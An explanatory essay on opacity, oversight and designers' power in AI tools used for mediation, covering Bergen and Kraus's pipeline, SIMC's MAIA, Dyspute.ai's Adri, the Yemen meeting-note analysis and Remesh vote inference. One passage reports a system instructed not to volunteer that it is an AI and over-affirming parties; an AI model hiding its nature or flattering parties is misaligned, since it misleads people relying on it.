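# Opaque AI methods in mediation: what people can oversee, and who gains power

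## Mediation and the AI systems used in it

In mediation, a third party helps disputants reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. The disputants, called the parties, may be people, groups or states, such as a divorcing couple, two companies or the two sides of a civil war. Mediators have begun to use artificial intelligence to sort what the parties say, estimate what each would accept, and draft statements or settlement terms. Often neither the mediator nor the parties can follow how the system reached its result.

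### What a mediator does

A judge hears both sides and decides the dispute, as does an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose ruling the parties agree in advance to accept. Both normally give reasons, which a losing party can check for mistakes. A mediator does not decide the dispute. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), in its notes on mediation, describes the mediator's task as helping the parties communicate so that they can find a solution themselves. A settlement can become binding once the parties agree to it, but any party may walk away before then. The settlement document lists the terms, and nobody publishes an account of why the parties chose them over others.

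Mediators do much of their work in private. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professional mediators in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and 13 of them described using caucuses, which are separate meetings with each side. In a caucus, a party can admit a weakness without losing face in front of an opponent, and the mediator can ask blunt questions. One interviewee asks, "Could you actually pay this?" The mediator hears confidences from both sides and has to judge what to pass on. Another interviewee retold the textbook story of two people fighting over an orange. When somebody asks why they want it, it turns out that one needs the pulp and the other the rind, so each can have the whole part they need instead of half the orange. Mediators who handle business and small-claims cases push harder towards a solution than those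 who handle divorces or workplace quarrels.

The secrecy of mediation limits the data available to developers who want to build AI for it. The American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for construction cases in September 2025, and its developers could train it on the reasoning in more than 1,500 past awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). Mediators leave no comparable archive. The peace researcher Hirblinger (2022) observes in *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)* that confidentiality clauses commonly bind mediators, and that they guard their expertise like the secrets of a guild.

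### Models, training, inference and pipelines

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote out. During training, an automatic procedure makes repeated small adjustments to a very large set of numbers inside the program until its results fit the examples in the data. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, is first trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. Inference is the computation that the finished model performs each time somebody uses it, turning one input, such as a party's opening statement, into one output, such as a summary of that statement. This differs from the everyday sense of inference as a conclusion that a person draws from evidence.

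An AI model is usually one part of a pipeline, the whole chain of steps from the parties' words to the output, including those people do by hand. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) built a pipeline for pre-mediation, the private conversation that prepares a party for the joint session. Its four modules all use the same language model, GPT-4o, with different written instructions. One module estimates eleven things about the party, including priorities, emotional state and willingness to cooperate. A second uses those estimates to hold the conversation. A third checks every draft message before the party sees it, and either approves it or sends it back. The fourth writes a report for the human mediator.

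People made all the choices that shape this pipeline, and small ones mattered. One line of the instructions told the model not to mention being an AI when it introduced itself, but to admit it if asked. In the first version, 36.6% of the system's messages affirmed what the party had said, about twice the rate of the human mediators in the same experiment, and the checking module rejected only 2.6% of drafts. Bergen and Kraus kept the same underlying model but rewrote the instructions so that it would challenge parties more, and the affirming share fell to 16.8%. Different students tried the two versions, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests what a designer can change with a few sentences. A designer here is anyone who chooses the model, the data, the instructions or the settings.

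### Current uses

In peace mediation, teams have experimented with software that sorts meeting notes. In one project, data scientists and legal anthropologists worked with the office of the UN Special Envoy for Yemen on a large stock of notes from meetings with the conflict parties, and published the work in 2021. According to Hirblinger, human note-takers had written the notes, and the mediation team named the main topics. The data scientists picked ready-made methods, set the statistical parameters and tried out queries, and the whole group interpreted the resulting charts of issues and positions. The project used BERT, an early language model, to measure how far apart the parties stood. BERT builds in a particular linguistic idea of what a "position" is. Some mediators now use general-purpose models for similar work. Jeffrey Seul, a mediator who teaches at Harvard Law School, described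 using them to find blind spots and generate options, according to the Belfer Center's *AI and the Future of Conflict Resolution*, a summary from May 2025. Organised use of AI in mediation is still new. Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), which drew on consultations with mediators and technology firms, still recommended that the field find uses and pilot them.

Online consultation of large populations has gone further, since the UN has used it in live peace processes. By 2020 the Yemen envoy's office had tested a system for real-time dialogue with several hundred people on topics such as a nationwide ceasefire. Its developers had particular trouble getting it to handle the region's Arabic dialects. On 17 January 2021 Stephanie Williams, then acting head of the UN mission in Libya, held an AI-assisted chat with 1,000 Libyans, according to Conciliation Resources' *AI and the future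 of mediation*. In a prototype that Hirblinger describes, moderators choose the topics, and participants answer and then vote on one another's answers. Algorithms process the language and calculate results for the whole group from a limited number of votes, and the moderators read those results before setting the next round.

The Singapore International Mediation Centre (SIMC) has a tool in regular use for case preparation, the Mediation AI Assistant (MAIA), which it launched on 28 August 2024 (SIMC, *Singapore International Mediation Centre celebrates a decade of growth, unveils AI-powered tool*, 2024). From the parties' documents, MAIA produces summaries, a chronology, a list of the people involved and a table of where the parties agree and differ. It can also draft a settlement agreement for the lawyers to revise. *Use of data, technology, and artificial intelligence tools for enhanced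 accountability* (2025), by SIMC's chief executive, Chuan, gives the example of 1,107 pages processed in 40 seconds. MAIA uses only the uploaded documents and does not search the web, and SIMC deletes the data soon after processing. SIMC staff regularly check the annotations in MAIA's outputs. During the pilot they checked every annotation and found them all accurate, but this is SIMC's own figure, and checking annotations does not test for omissions. Feedback from 16 mediations was mostly positive. One mediator found the output useful "but only after first reading all the materials", which loses much of the time saved but is a good way to notice omissions. Another thought the suggested options were generic. By then MAIA was evidently doing more than organising documents, and Chuan's slides list the parties' possible interests and needs among its outputs. *Dialogue, Innovation, and Connection*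 (SIMC, 2025) reports that SIMC unveiled a second version later in 2025.

Systems that draft group statements are still experimental. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in the journal *Science* in October 2024. According to Bergen and Kraus's summary, it generates several candidate statements from the opinions of a group's members, predicts how much each member would like each statement, and ranks the statements accordingly. The groups discussed social and political questions, with no dispute to settle and no agreement to sign.

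Most AI mediation tools assist a trained mediator, according to the Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation*, but some chatbots on the market run the mediation themselves. One of these, Dyspute.ai's Adri, handles small two-party disputes such as a withheld deposit. Renee Jackson, who founded Dyspute.ai, explained the process in MedAItion's *Meet Adri*. Each party has a private intake chat with Adri, which then immediately makes a non-binding settlement proposal. The parties vote on the proposal and see each other's votes, but their comments to Adri stay private. Adri uses those comments to revise the proposal. The test version of March 2025 involved no human mediator, and many testers said they would feel more comfortable with one. Dyspute.ai therefore offers the version it released in January 2026 to professional mediators, who can read everything, including the private chats, and decide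 when to step in. Jackson said a mediator with hundreds of cases can leave alone those that are going smoothly. When she gave this account, pilots with mediation providers were only beginning to produce case data.

### How well the systems do

In February 2026 UNCITRAL held a two-day colloquium in New York on AI and remote proceedings in dispute resolution. In March it filed a review of the evidence by Mark McLaughlin of the Singapore International Dispute Resolution Academy. In *AI and Mediation*, McLaughlin sorts the tasks into three tiers and finds that the evidence is strongest for the lowest-stakes tasks.

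There is strong evidence that AI can handle administrative and preparatory tasks well. In a February 2025 comparison of legal AI tools with lawyers, the best tool answered questions about documents with 94.8% accuracy against the lawyers' 70.1%, and summarised with 77.2% against 50.3%. The lawyers were still better at marking up contracts. These tests covered legal work, and McLaughlin applies the results to mediation because the tasks seem similar. Newer models have since replaced the ones behind those tools. However, specialised legal research products invented or misstated material in 17% to 33% of cases, and a mediator who passed on a non-existent precedent could badly distort the bargaining.

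The evidence on AI for analytical and strategic tasks is mixed. In an experiment with 50 written disputes, GPT-4o matched or beat people at choosing how to intervene in 62% of cases and at writing the message in 84%, but the people were annotators with varying legal knowledge. In the Habermas Machine study, which had 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human-written one 56% of the time, but the human writers were untrained volunteers.

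McLaughlin reads the evidence as counting against AI on interpersonal and culturally sensitive tasks. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI-written replies made people feel heard, but the effect dropped when people learned that a machine had written them. GPT models released up to 2024 also leaned towards Western, English-speaking values unless users prompted them otherwise. The first result is partly about disclosure. It shows that the source of a reply matters to readers, not that the replies were poor, and a party in mediation would usually expect to know the source.

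McLaughlin's sharpest conclusion was that no study had compared AI with a trained, professional mediator on any task, and that the literature therefore overstates how well AI does. Bergen and Kraus then reported such a comparison in June 2026. In their experiment, 38 students prepared for a role-played quarrel between roommates, 20 with the pipeline and 18 with what the paper calls professional human mediators. Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 on a five-point scale with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the humans. The AI also estimated the students' preferences with about a third less error than the human mediators. But students who had talked to the AI came to rate the disputed issues as slightly more important on average, while those who had talked to a person rated them as less important, which suggests that the AI left people more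 fixed in their positions.

This is weak evidence that the two are equal. The conversations lasted eight to ten minutes, and no one went on to negotiate. Most of the measures were the students' own ratings, and the paper doesn't give the number of mediators or their credentials. Bergen and Kraus tested whether each group improved, which is weaker than testing whether the groups differed.

Two other studies from 2026 cover the negotiation itself, but neither used trained mediators. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play a seller in a dispute with an AI buyer, with an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or none. Talks failed in 47.3% of the AI-mediated disputes, 58.0% of the human-mediated ones and 54.2% of those with no mediator, differences small enough to be chance. The AI mediator calmed the sellers somewhat, as measured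 by another language model that labeled their emotions. It also proposed trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, against 7% for the novices, which makes it a rather directive mediator. *SoCRATES* (2026) tested eight language models as mediators in 600 simulated disputes each and compared the results with the same disputes left unmediated. McLaughlin's gap still seems open for live sessions.

### The claim about opacity and power

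McLaughlin asked the colloquium whether a mediator who presents an AI-generated settlement structure largely unchanged is doing preparation or intervention. The evidence could not settle the question. The parties can still refuse the proposal, but they cannot examine its origin and would be relying on a mediator who may not be able to examine it either.

Writing about armed conflicts in 2022, Hirblinger argued that systems that are not transparent give people little opportunity for oversight and may lead to a "concentration of power in the hands of those who design the systems" and approve their functions and outputs. The designers of MAIA or Adri include the people who choose the language models and write their instructions. An approver, who may also be a designer, is the person whose consent lets an output be used or shown to the parties, such as a mediator who adopts MAIA's table of differences.

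Hirblinger raised this as a possibility for research to examine, and noted that nobody had yet studied how people and machines interact in such peacemaking systems. The claim also links human oversight to designers' power, though the two could vary separately. People might oversee an opaque system quite well by controlling its inputs and checking its outputs. Designers might also hold a great deal of power over a system whose workings everyone can see.

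## What makes an AI method opaque, and to whom

People can differ a great deal in how much of the same AI system they can follow. The engineer who built the pipeline knows which model it uses and what instructions it is given. The mediator, who has met privately with both sides, knows what information went into it. A party to the mediation may know neither. Hirblinger's warning about systems that are not transparent therefore applies differently to each of them.

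### Opacity as a relation

Much of the philosophical work on opacity builds on a definition from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly the parts that matter for judging whether the result is justified. Which parts those are depends on the process and to some extent on the person. One reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to write down. For a program's chart of the parties' positions, the relevant elements would include which meetings the notes covered, who translated the notes, and how the program decided that two remarks concerned the same issue.

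Since the definition mentions a time, opacity can end. Humphreys's critics suggested that new mathematics might one day solve equations that scientists can now handle only by simulation, and Humphreys agreed that the opacity would then disappear. In a stronger sense, a process is essentially opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, because no individual or group could in practice reproduce or understand so many fast steps. A large scientific collaboration is different because each part of the work has a member who understands it, even though no member understands everything.

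Taken literally, the basic definition makes a process opaque to anyone who misses even one relevant element. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. *Opacity thought through* proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Under that definition, methods can be compared, and a list of steps is not enough without understanding. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that some opacity, particularly in simulation and machine learning, does not come from the person's limitations at all. That may be right about where the difficulty originates, but access still differs from person to person, and any claim about who gains power has to account for that. For mediation, it is therefore useful to call a method opaque to a given person when that person cannot know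 the steps that led to an output and why they led there.

### Three sources and their remedies

In a 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and form of learned models. *What's happening inside the black box* (2016), a summary of Burrell's argument, gives a different remedy for each.

Companies keep their methods secret so that competitors cannot copy them, and agencies keep theirs secret so that people cannot adjust their behaviour to get a better result. Because this secrecy is a human choice, it can be ended. Legislators can change the law, a court can order disclosure, or an auditor can inspect the system while its details stay hidden from everyone else.

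None of this helps someone who cannot read the output. The summary of Burrell suggests teaching programming in schools and training journalists who can explain technical matters to the public. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) points to the quicker option of calling an expert, as courts already do with complicated evidence. A mediator could do the same, although in a bitter dispute each side may want its own expert.

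Even experts cannot explain an output when the difficulty lies in the model itself. Training produces calculations over thousands of variables at once, and these need not correspond to any reasons a person would recognise. According to the summary of Burrell, the only solution is to redesign the system so that it doesn't rely on such a model. Chesterman's further options are to find new forms of explanation, to accept that nobody can explain some outputs, or to keep machines away from certain decisions. Acceptance has a respectable precedent in medicine, where doctors use treatments that nobody fully understands because clinical trials have shown that they work, but AI mediation has few such trials.

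### What there is to know about a program

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) considers what skilled people with full access to a system still find hard to understand. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm, the general rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code implements those rules. Run transparency means knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with the data and hardware used in that run.

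A person can have any one of these without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which calculation they wanted, and two standard software packages performed it. They didn't find the coding errors, which the whole field had missed, until they compared the results. They had known the algorithm without knowing the code well enough. Knowing the code isn't always enough either, because cosmic rays can corrupt the data aboard a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the program won't reveal that this happened on a particular flight.

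Creel also corrects Humphreys by pointing out that the main obstacle to checking a computation is its length, not its speed. A computer works too fast for anyone to watch, but a programmer can read the record afterwards. For a complex program, checking that record could take more than a lifetime. Even someone who followed one input all the way through would not know how the system treats other inputs, or how much each step contributed to the result.

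### Three cases

COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, is opaque almost entirely because its formula is secret. Chesterman describes how a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, citing a high COMPAS score among the reasons. The company treats the formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the defence lawyer could see how it had produced the score. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and, judging by its documentation, people could interpret the formula if the company published it. Publication would also show judges that the score ignores how serious the current crime is, which Rudin suspects many do not know.

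Publishing the formula would give outsiders functional and probably structural transparency, but they would still need to know about the particular run. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant, which somebody has to type in. If 1% of the entries are wrong and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a form contains at least one is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Rudin reports that such errors have sometimes determined bail decisions. Defendants need to see their own forms to find them. Similarly, a mediation centre that scored each dispute by a short private formula could remove most of the opacity by publishing the formula and showing each party the figures entered for that party.

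A topic model sorts documents into themes according to which words tend to occur together. Suppose a mediation team runs an open-source topic model on its meeting notes. Nothing about the method is secret, since textbooks explain the mathematics and anyone can download the code. A party without statistical training would need help to understand it, which a statistician could give. Scale is a moderate problem, because a model with 50 themes and a vocabulary of 10,000 words contains half a million numbers. An expert can inspect any one theme closely but cannot take in the whole model.

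The bigger gap is in knowing how the program was run. Somebody on the team chose the number of themes and which common words to discard, and the program usually starts from a random arrangement. Changing any of these can change the themes. The program produces only lists of words, which a person then gives names such as "security" or "public salaries". Without seeing the settings and the notes, even a scholar who knows the algorithm and the code perfectly cannot say why the ceasefire and the ports ended up under the same theme.

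Language models with public weights are a harder case. Weights are the numbers set during training, and some developers publish them so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. This helps mediators because confidential notes can stay in the office, other people can test the same model, and no company can replace it halfway through a negotiation. Publishing the weights also removes some of the secrecy, though developers often keep the training data private.

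Access to a model's weights does little about the problem of scale. Creel notes that someone with the weights and the input could in principle trace the response of every unit in a network. For a model with eight billion weights, that means roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each word fragment it produces. At one operation a second, a person would need about 500 years to work out a single fragment. They would then know every step but still might not know why the model produced "withdrawal" rather than "redeployment" in a draft ceasefire. Engineers know the training algorithm, but training produced a second algorithm, which maps text to text, and nobody wrote it down, so in Creel's terms the model lacks functional transparency even for its makers.

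Whether such a model is also essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense depends on what counts as a relevant element. If every multiplication counts, it is, because no human being can ever know them all, but if a few thousand larger patterns are enough, the opacity could be temporary, like that of the equations awaiting new mathematics. For now, publishing a model's weights does not make it understandable. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the habit of assuming that people who can see a system can also know how it works and govern it.

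### Confidential inputs

Confidentiality also makes AI results hard to check in mediation, even when the method is public and simple. Checking a particular result requires running the same program on the same data, and in mediation the data are what the parties said in confidence. An outside scholar has none of it. Each party has its own statements and documents but not what the other side told the mediator in a private meeting, so it cannot repeat the analysis either. Often only the mediator's team can, and the team would then be checking its own work.

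Exclusive data also cause problems outside mediation. In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) observe that a company or agency is often the only one with the data behind its scoring system, which makes it very hard for outsiders to reconstruct the system or build a rival. That secrecy mainly serves the organisation, whereas secrecy in mediation protects the parties, who would stop being candid without it. A court order to publish everything would therefore damage the mediation process it was meant to improve.

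Partial remedies exist. Each party can check how the system represented its own statements, which it knows best. An auditor whom both sides trust could rerun the analysis under a duty of confidentiality. Developers can publish results on invented disputes, as Bergen and Kraus did with quarrelling roommates, though these results show how the system behaves in general, not what happened in a given case. Any later check requires someone to have kept the inputs, the settings and the exact version of the model. Deleting data soon after processing, as SIMC does with MAIA, is good for confidentiality, but a later check is then possible only if the parties kept their documents and the same version of the system is still available.

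### Opacity as a choice

Much of this opacity is optional, according to two lines of argument, one from law and one from computer science. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone makes the first in a short essay, *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, which discusses nH Predict, a tool that an American health insurer used to decide how long elderly patients should receive care after leaving hospital. The insurer resisted disclosure for years. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed against a denial won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. Those two figures reveal a serious problem, and the company could have published them without disclosing any code. Cofone and Strandburg add that the decision-maker controls how technically opaque the system is by choosing the algorithm.

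Error rates are harder to get in mediation because no authority can declare a settlement proposal wrong, the way an appeal can overturn a denial of care. A mediation centre could still count how often parties corrected the system's summary of their position, or how often mediators rejected a draft. It could also publish the instructions it gives a language model. These are in ordinary language, so the parties could read them without an expert, even if nobody can predict exactly how the model will respond to them.

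Cofone is sceptical of the argument that disclosure lets people game a system. Gaming is a real danger only if people can easily change what the system measures without improving their true standing. A borrower who pays bills on time to raise a credit score, for example, really does become a better risk. The danger is greater in mediation. If a system uses what a party says to estimate the lowest offer that party would accept, the party can easily exaggerate its needs without changing them. There is a decent case for not telling the parties exactly how such an estimate works during the talks, but it does not extend to the mediator or an auditor. Cofone and Strandburg recommend deciding separately what each audience should see.

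The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and disputes that complex models are usually needed. She argues that simple models often predict as well as complex ones when the data come as a table of meaningful facts. A program called CORELS found a one-sentence rule for predicting arrest within two years: predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS.

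CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of complexity. With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard in general, but for the Florida data it took less than a minute.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, explain why simple models so often predict as well as complex ones. When chance strongly affects an outcome, many quite different models predict it about equally well, and with so many, some are likely to be simple. They compared seven methods on credit records with 23 facts about each borrower. Accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%, and the most accurate model was one that people can interpret. An eight-layer neural network scored 72.2%, and a decision tree with seven endpoints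 reached about 72%. The good models also relied on different facts about the borrowers, so whoever picks one is making a choice that accuracy alone does not determine.

Rudin tentatively proposes that, for high-stakes decisions, nobody be allowed to deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would make sellers report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. Both rules seem sensible for scores. However, Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that mathematicians have proved trade-offs between accuracy and explainability, though they think the loss is often small. Rudin and colleagues' claim for interpretable models is also mainly about noisy data in tables, and much of what a mediator works with is talk.

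### Where a simpler method would serve

Some mediation tasks don't need a learned model. If the parties answer the same questionnaire, a spreadsheet can show where they agree. If each party divides 100 points among the issues, a published formula can help find trades in which both give up something they value less than what they get. A party can check the arithmetic by hand, and the mediator can explain it in a few minutes.

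Predictions from case files are a good candidate for Rudin's approach. Whether a small claim will settle, and for roughly how much, probably depends on a few recorded facts and a lot of luck. A short list of rules might predict this as well as a more complex model, but there are too few past cases to test it on.

Sorting meeting notes falls in between. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) presents a method for explaining predictions from tables and excludes free text unless someone first turns it into features that people can interpret. In mediation, two readers can do this by labeling each remark with its issue and position, using written definitions that the parties have seen. The labels can then simply be counted. Rudin describes something similar from a project on New York City's electrical grid, where the records included free-text repair tickets. The most accurate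 predictors were simple models built on meaningful features that the team had worked out by studying the data. Labeling takes time, though. At two minutes a page, a file of 1,100 pages would take one reader about 37 hours. That may be worthwhile for a long peace process, but it is plainly not for a dispute over a deposit.

No known simple method does nearly as well as a large language model at open-ended language work, such as summarising an unfamiliar file, drafting a joint statement or talking privately with a party. Templates can supply standard clauses, but not the wording for a new compromise.

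Opacity in language models is a matter of degree, and designers may soon have some choice about it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights that must pass its results through an extra layer before it produces text. The layer represents more than 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels. Their contributions to each word are additive, so a user can see how much each concept added. A user can also trace an output to parts of the input and to similar training data. The model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that needed 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. They also found that the penalty from the extra layer does not grow as models get larger.

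The layer sits near the end of the computation, and an ordinary network still computes the concepts from the input. Some of the output also passes through a channel without human labels. A mediator using such a model might learn that a concept like "military retreat" had pushed a draft towards the word "withdrawal", but not why the concept had become active. Steerling-8B is also far smaller than the leading commercial models, and a mediator who chose it today would probably get weaker drafts.

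## How the systems get from the parties' words to an output

Most AI systems for mediation combine easily understood steps with ones that nobody can follow. A large model may do one step, a short formula the next, and a person the one after. Hirblinger therefore recommends studying the people and machines together as one hybrid system.

An auditor, or another outsider whom the parties trust with the confidential material, can check a step in two ways. Recomputing the step means repeating it from the same inputs to see whether the result is the same. Inspecting it means looking at its input and output and judging whether the step was reasonable. Some steps allow only one of these checks. A computer can repeat a hundred million multiplications exactly, but the person running it can't judge them because the numbers mean nothing to them. A bilingual reader can judge a translation, but it can't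 be recomputed because a second translator would word it differently.

### Meeting notes from Yemen

*Supporting peace negotiations in the Yemen war through machine learning* (Arana-Catania, van Lier and Procter, 2022) describes work with a mediation organisation that ran less formal talks in support of the UN envoy. The organisation had about 178,000 words of notes from 14 sessions in 2018 and 2019, and wanted to know whether the parties were moving closer together.

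A member of the mediation team had taken the notes in Arabic, recording each speaker's main arguments and leaving out hesitations and other signs of feeling. A professional translator then put the notes into English. Nobody can recompute either step. An outsider could inspect the translation by comparing it with the Arabic, but could check the notes only against a recording or the memories of people who were in the room. A program then cleaned the text and arranged it in a table, with the speaker, organisation and date beside each comment. This step is easy to recompute and inspect.

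Next, the comments had to go under headings. The mediators drew up 18 issues from their own experience and gave each some keywords. For "The South", these included "reparations", "independence" and "autonomy". The program added words of similar meaning and filed a comment under every issue whose words it contained. To judge similarity it used GloVe, a public list that gives each of 400,000 words its own row of 300 numbers, based on how the words occur together in Wikipedia and news reports. If *a* and *b* are the rows for two words, their cosine similarity is

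cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The similarity score is 1 when the two rows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers counted words as similar if they scored at least 0.4, and raised this minimum to as much as 0.6 when a search produced more than 1,000 words. An outsider can recompute every match and inspect the words the program added, because the program lists them. However, the 18 issues and the 0.4 minimum don't come from a calculation. The researchers and mediators adjusted the keywords and settings together until the results made sense to them.

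The team also wanted to find issues it had not thought of, and for this it used topic models. The researchers tried two methods, with between 5 and 30 topics, and preferred non-negative matrix factorisation. This method starts with a large table V, which has a row for each comment and a column for each word, and looks for two much smaller tables whose product is close to it:

V ≈ W × H.

W holds the strength of each topic in each comment, and H holds the strength of each word in each topic. The researchers' version calculates its starting point from the data instead of picking one at random, so an outsider with the notes and the published settings should get nearly the same topics by running it.

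People still made several choices that affected the topics. They left out statements that several parties had made jointly, because the topics looked clearer without them. They also wrote the labels. One large topic from 2019 had "political", "forces", "military", "conflict" and "war" among its top ten words, and the team called it "Sequencing", although none of the ten words refers to a sequence. The team had also read the topic's ten most typical comments, so the label may well be right, but only someone who reads those comments can judge.

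The last step measured how far apart the parties stood on each issue. BERT, the language model, turns a passage into 768 numbers that depend on the words and their context. The researchers split long texts into pieces and averaged the results, then used cosine similarity to compare each party with the others and with the average of the four main parties. BERT is public, so an outsider could recompute every distance. But the distances are hard to inspect, because none of the 768 numbers stands for anything a mediator could compare with a party's position. The numbers also reflect vocabulary, so a party that demands autonomy and one that refuses it could appear close together if they use much the same words.

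Arana-Catania and colleagues tested how stable the distances were by changing 10% of a party's text. The change moved the party about as far as the parties were from one another, so the differences lay within the margin of error. They sensibly advise mediators to treat the charts as a prompt for rereading the notes. They also found smaller distances under the topic model's headings than under the mediators' own, and suggest that talks organised around the model's headings might reach consensus more easily. But a topic model groups comments that share words, which would tend to reduce the distances whatever the parties thought.

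The mediators liked the results. Their team leader said the topics "generally matched how we understood things to be at the time". This is reassuring about the sorting, but the topics would also match if the model and the mediators shared a mistake. Staff at the envoy's office were most interested in the heat maps, grids of coloured tiles showing the distance between each pair of parties. The tiles show no margin of error. The talks had stopped by the time the project ended, so the team had no new sessions to try the tools on. The design usefully keeps every comment in the table, so a mediator who doubts a red tile can look up what the two parties said.

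### Predicted votes in large online dialogues

A mediator can go back and read 178,000 words of notes in a few days, but has no time to read every answer when a thousand people are typing at once. The organisers therefore ask participants to vote on one another's answers, and a program predicts the votes that nobody had time to cast. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 60 such UN dialogues since 2020, in places including Yemen, Iraq, Lebanon and Haiti, all on a commercial platform called Remesh.

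*Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (Bilich, Masood and colleagues, 2023) describes the design, which Remesh and UN staff worked out in 2019. Each round starts with an open question, whose wording anyone can inspect for bias. Participants answer it, then vote by agreeing or disagreeing with one answer or by choosing between two. A round takes a few minutes, so each person has time for about ten votes. The program then estimates what share of all participants agree with each answer.

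In an invented example, 1,000 people produce 300 statements and each person votes on 10 of them. The participants cast 10,000 of the 300,000 possible votes, and the program infers the other 290,000, or about 97%. Each statement receives about 33 real votes. If opinion were evenly split, a percentage based on 33 randomly sampled votes would have a margin of error of about 17 points.

To do better, the program uses what each person thought of other statements. It gives every pair of a person *i* and a statement *j* a score, m, for how much that person likes that statement, and every person a score, b, for how readily they agree with things in general. The chance that the person agrees is

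P(i agrees with j) = σ(mᵢⱼ + bᵢ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A total of 0 gives a 50% chance, and a total of 1 gives 73%. With so few votes, countless sets of scores would fit. The designers narrow them down by assuming that opinions follow a small number of patterns, so that people who have voted alike will go on voting alike. They do this by limiting the table's "nuclear norm", which favors simple patterns over complicated ones. The program then averages the chances over all participants to get the predicted share for each statement. The assumption is reasonable for a population in two camps. It probably works worst for people with unusual combinations of views, such as a supporter of one side who would accept the other side's main demand, and these are people a mediator would particularly want to find.

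An outsider with the votes, the program and its settings could recompute the predictions, apart from small differences caused by random steps in the fitting. Anyone can also count the real votes and see whether a predicted share looks odd beside them. An individual prediction, such as that participant 412 would accept foreign monitors at the port, is harder to judge because only that participant knows whether it is true.

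Bilich and colleagues tested the method on 110 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, with harmless questions such as what they liked to do in their free time. An average question drew 136 answers and 1,537 agree-or-disagree votes, about a tenth of those possible, plus nearly as many choices between two answers. The researchers hid some of the votes and had the program predict them. The program predicted 70–80% of the hidden votes correctly once there were about 15 votes per person, and more votes did not help much. At that point, it estimated the uncertainty in each predicted share at only 1.5 percentage points (one standard deviation).

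That figure looks too optimistic because it assumes that the program models opinion correctly. The researchers checked it by comparing two ways of calculating the uncertainty, not by holding a complete vote. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), published five years after they designed the system, still listed the margin of error for totals with inferred votes as a problem to solve.

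Even knowing how accurately a program predicts individual votes tells us little about how accurate its totals are. Suppose 80% of people support a ceasefire proposal and the program gets a random quarter of the votes wrong. It will report support of 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65%. A program that predicts "agree" for everyone would be right more often, 80% of the time, but would report 100% support. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme illustration in which 75% of the tested predictions are correct but a proposal's support falls from 80% to 40%.

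They also compared existing methods on four real consultations, with almost 90,000 participants, 22 languages and a million votes, or about 11 per person. Methods with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of opinion. Checking that a method is equally accurate for every group is not enough either. If one group supports a proposal and rejects another while a second group does the reverse, a program that predicts 50% support for everything is equally accurate for both groups but hides their disagreement. Similarly, when language models stand in for survey respondents, changes to the instructions can improve the match with individual people but worsen the match with the population, according to *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026).

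Designers can choose simpler methods. Lequeu and colleagues note that Polis, another consultation platform, replaces each missing vote with the average of the votes the statement received, which anyone can do with a calculator. Remesh has instead made its method more complex, and now combines voting patterns with a language model's analysis of the statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives the reported accuracy as 75 to 80%. That isn't clearly better than the results from 2019, though the tests probably differed.

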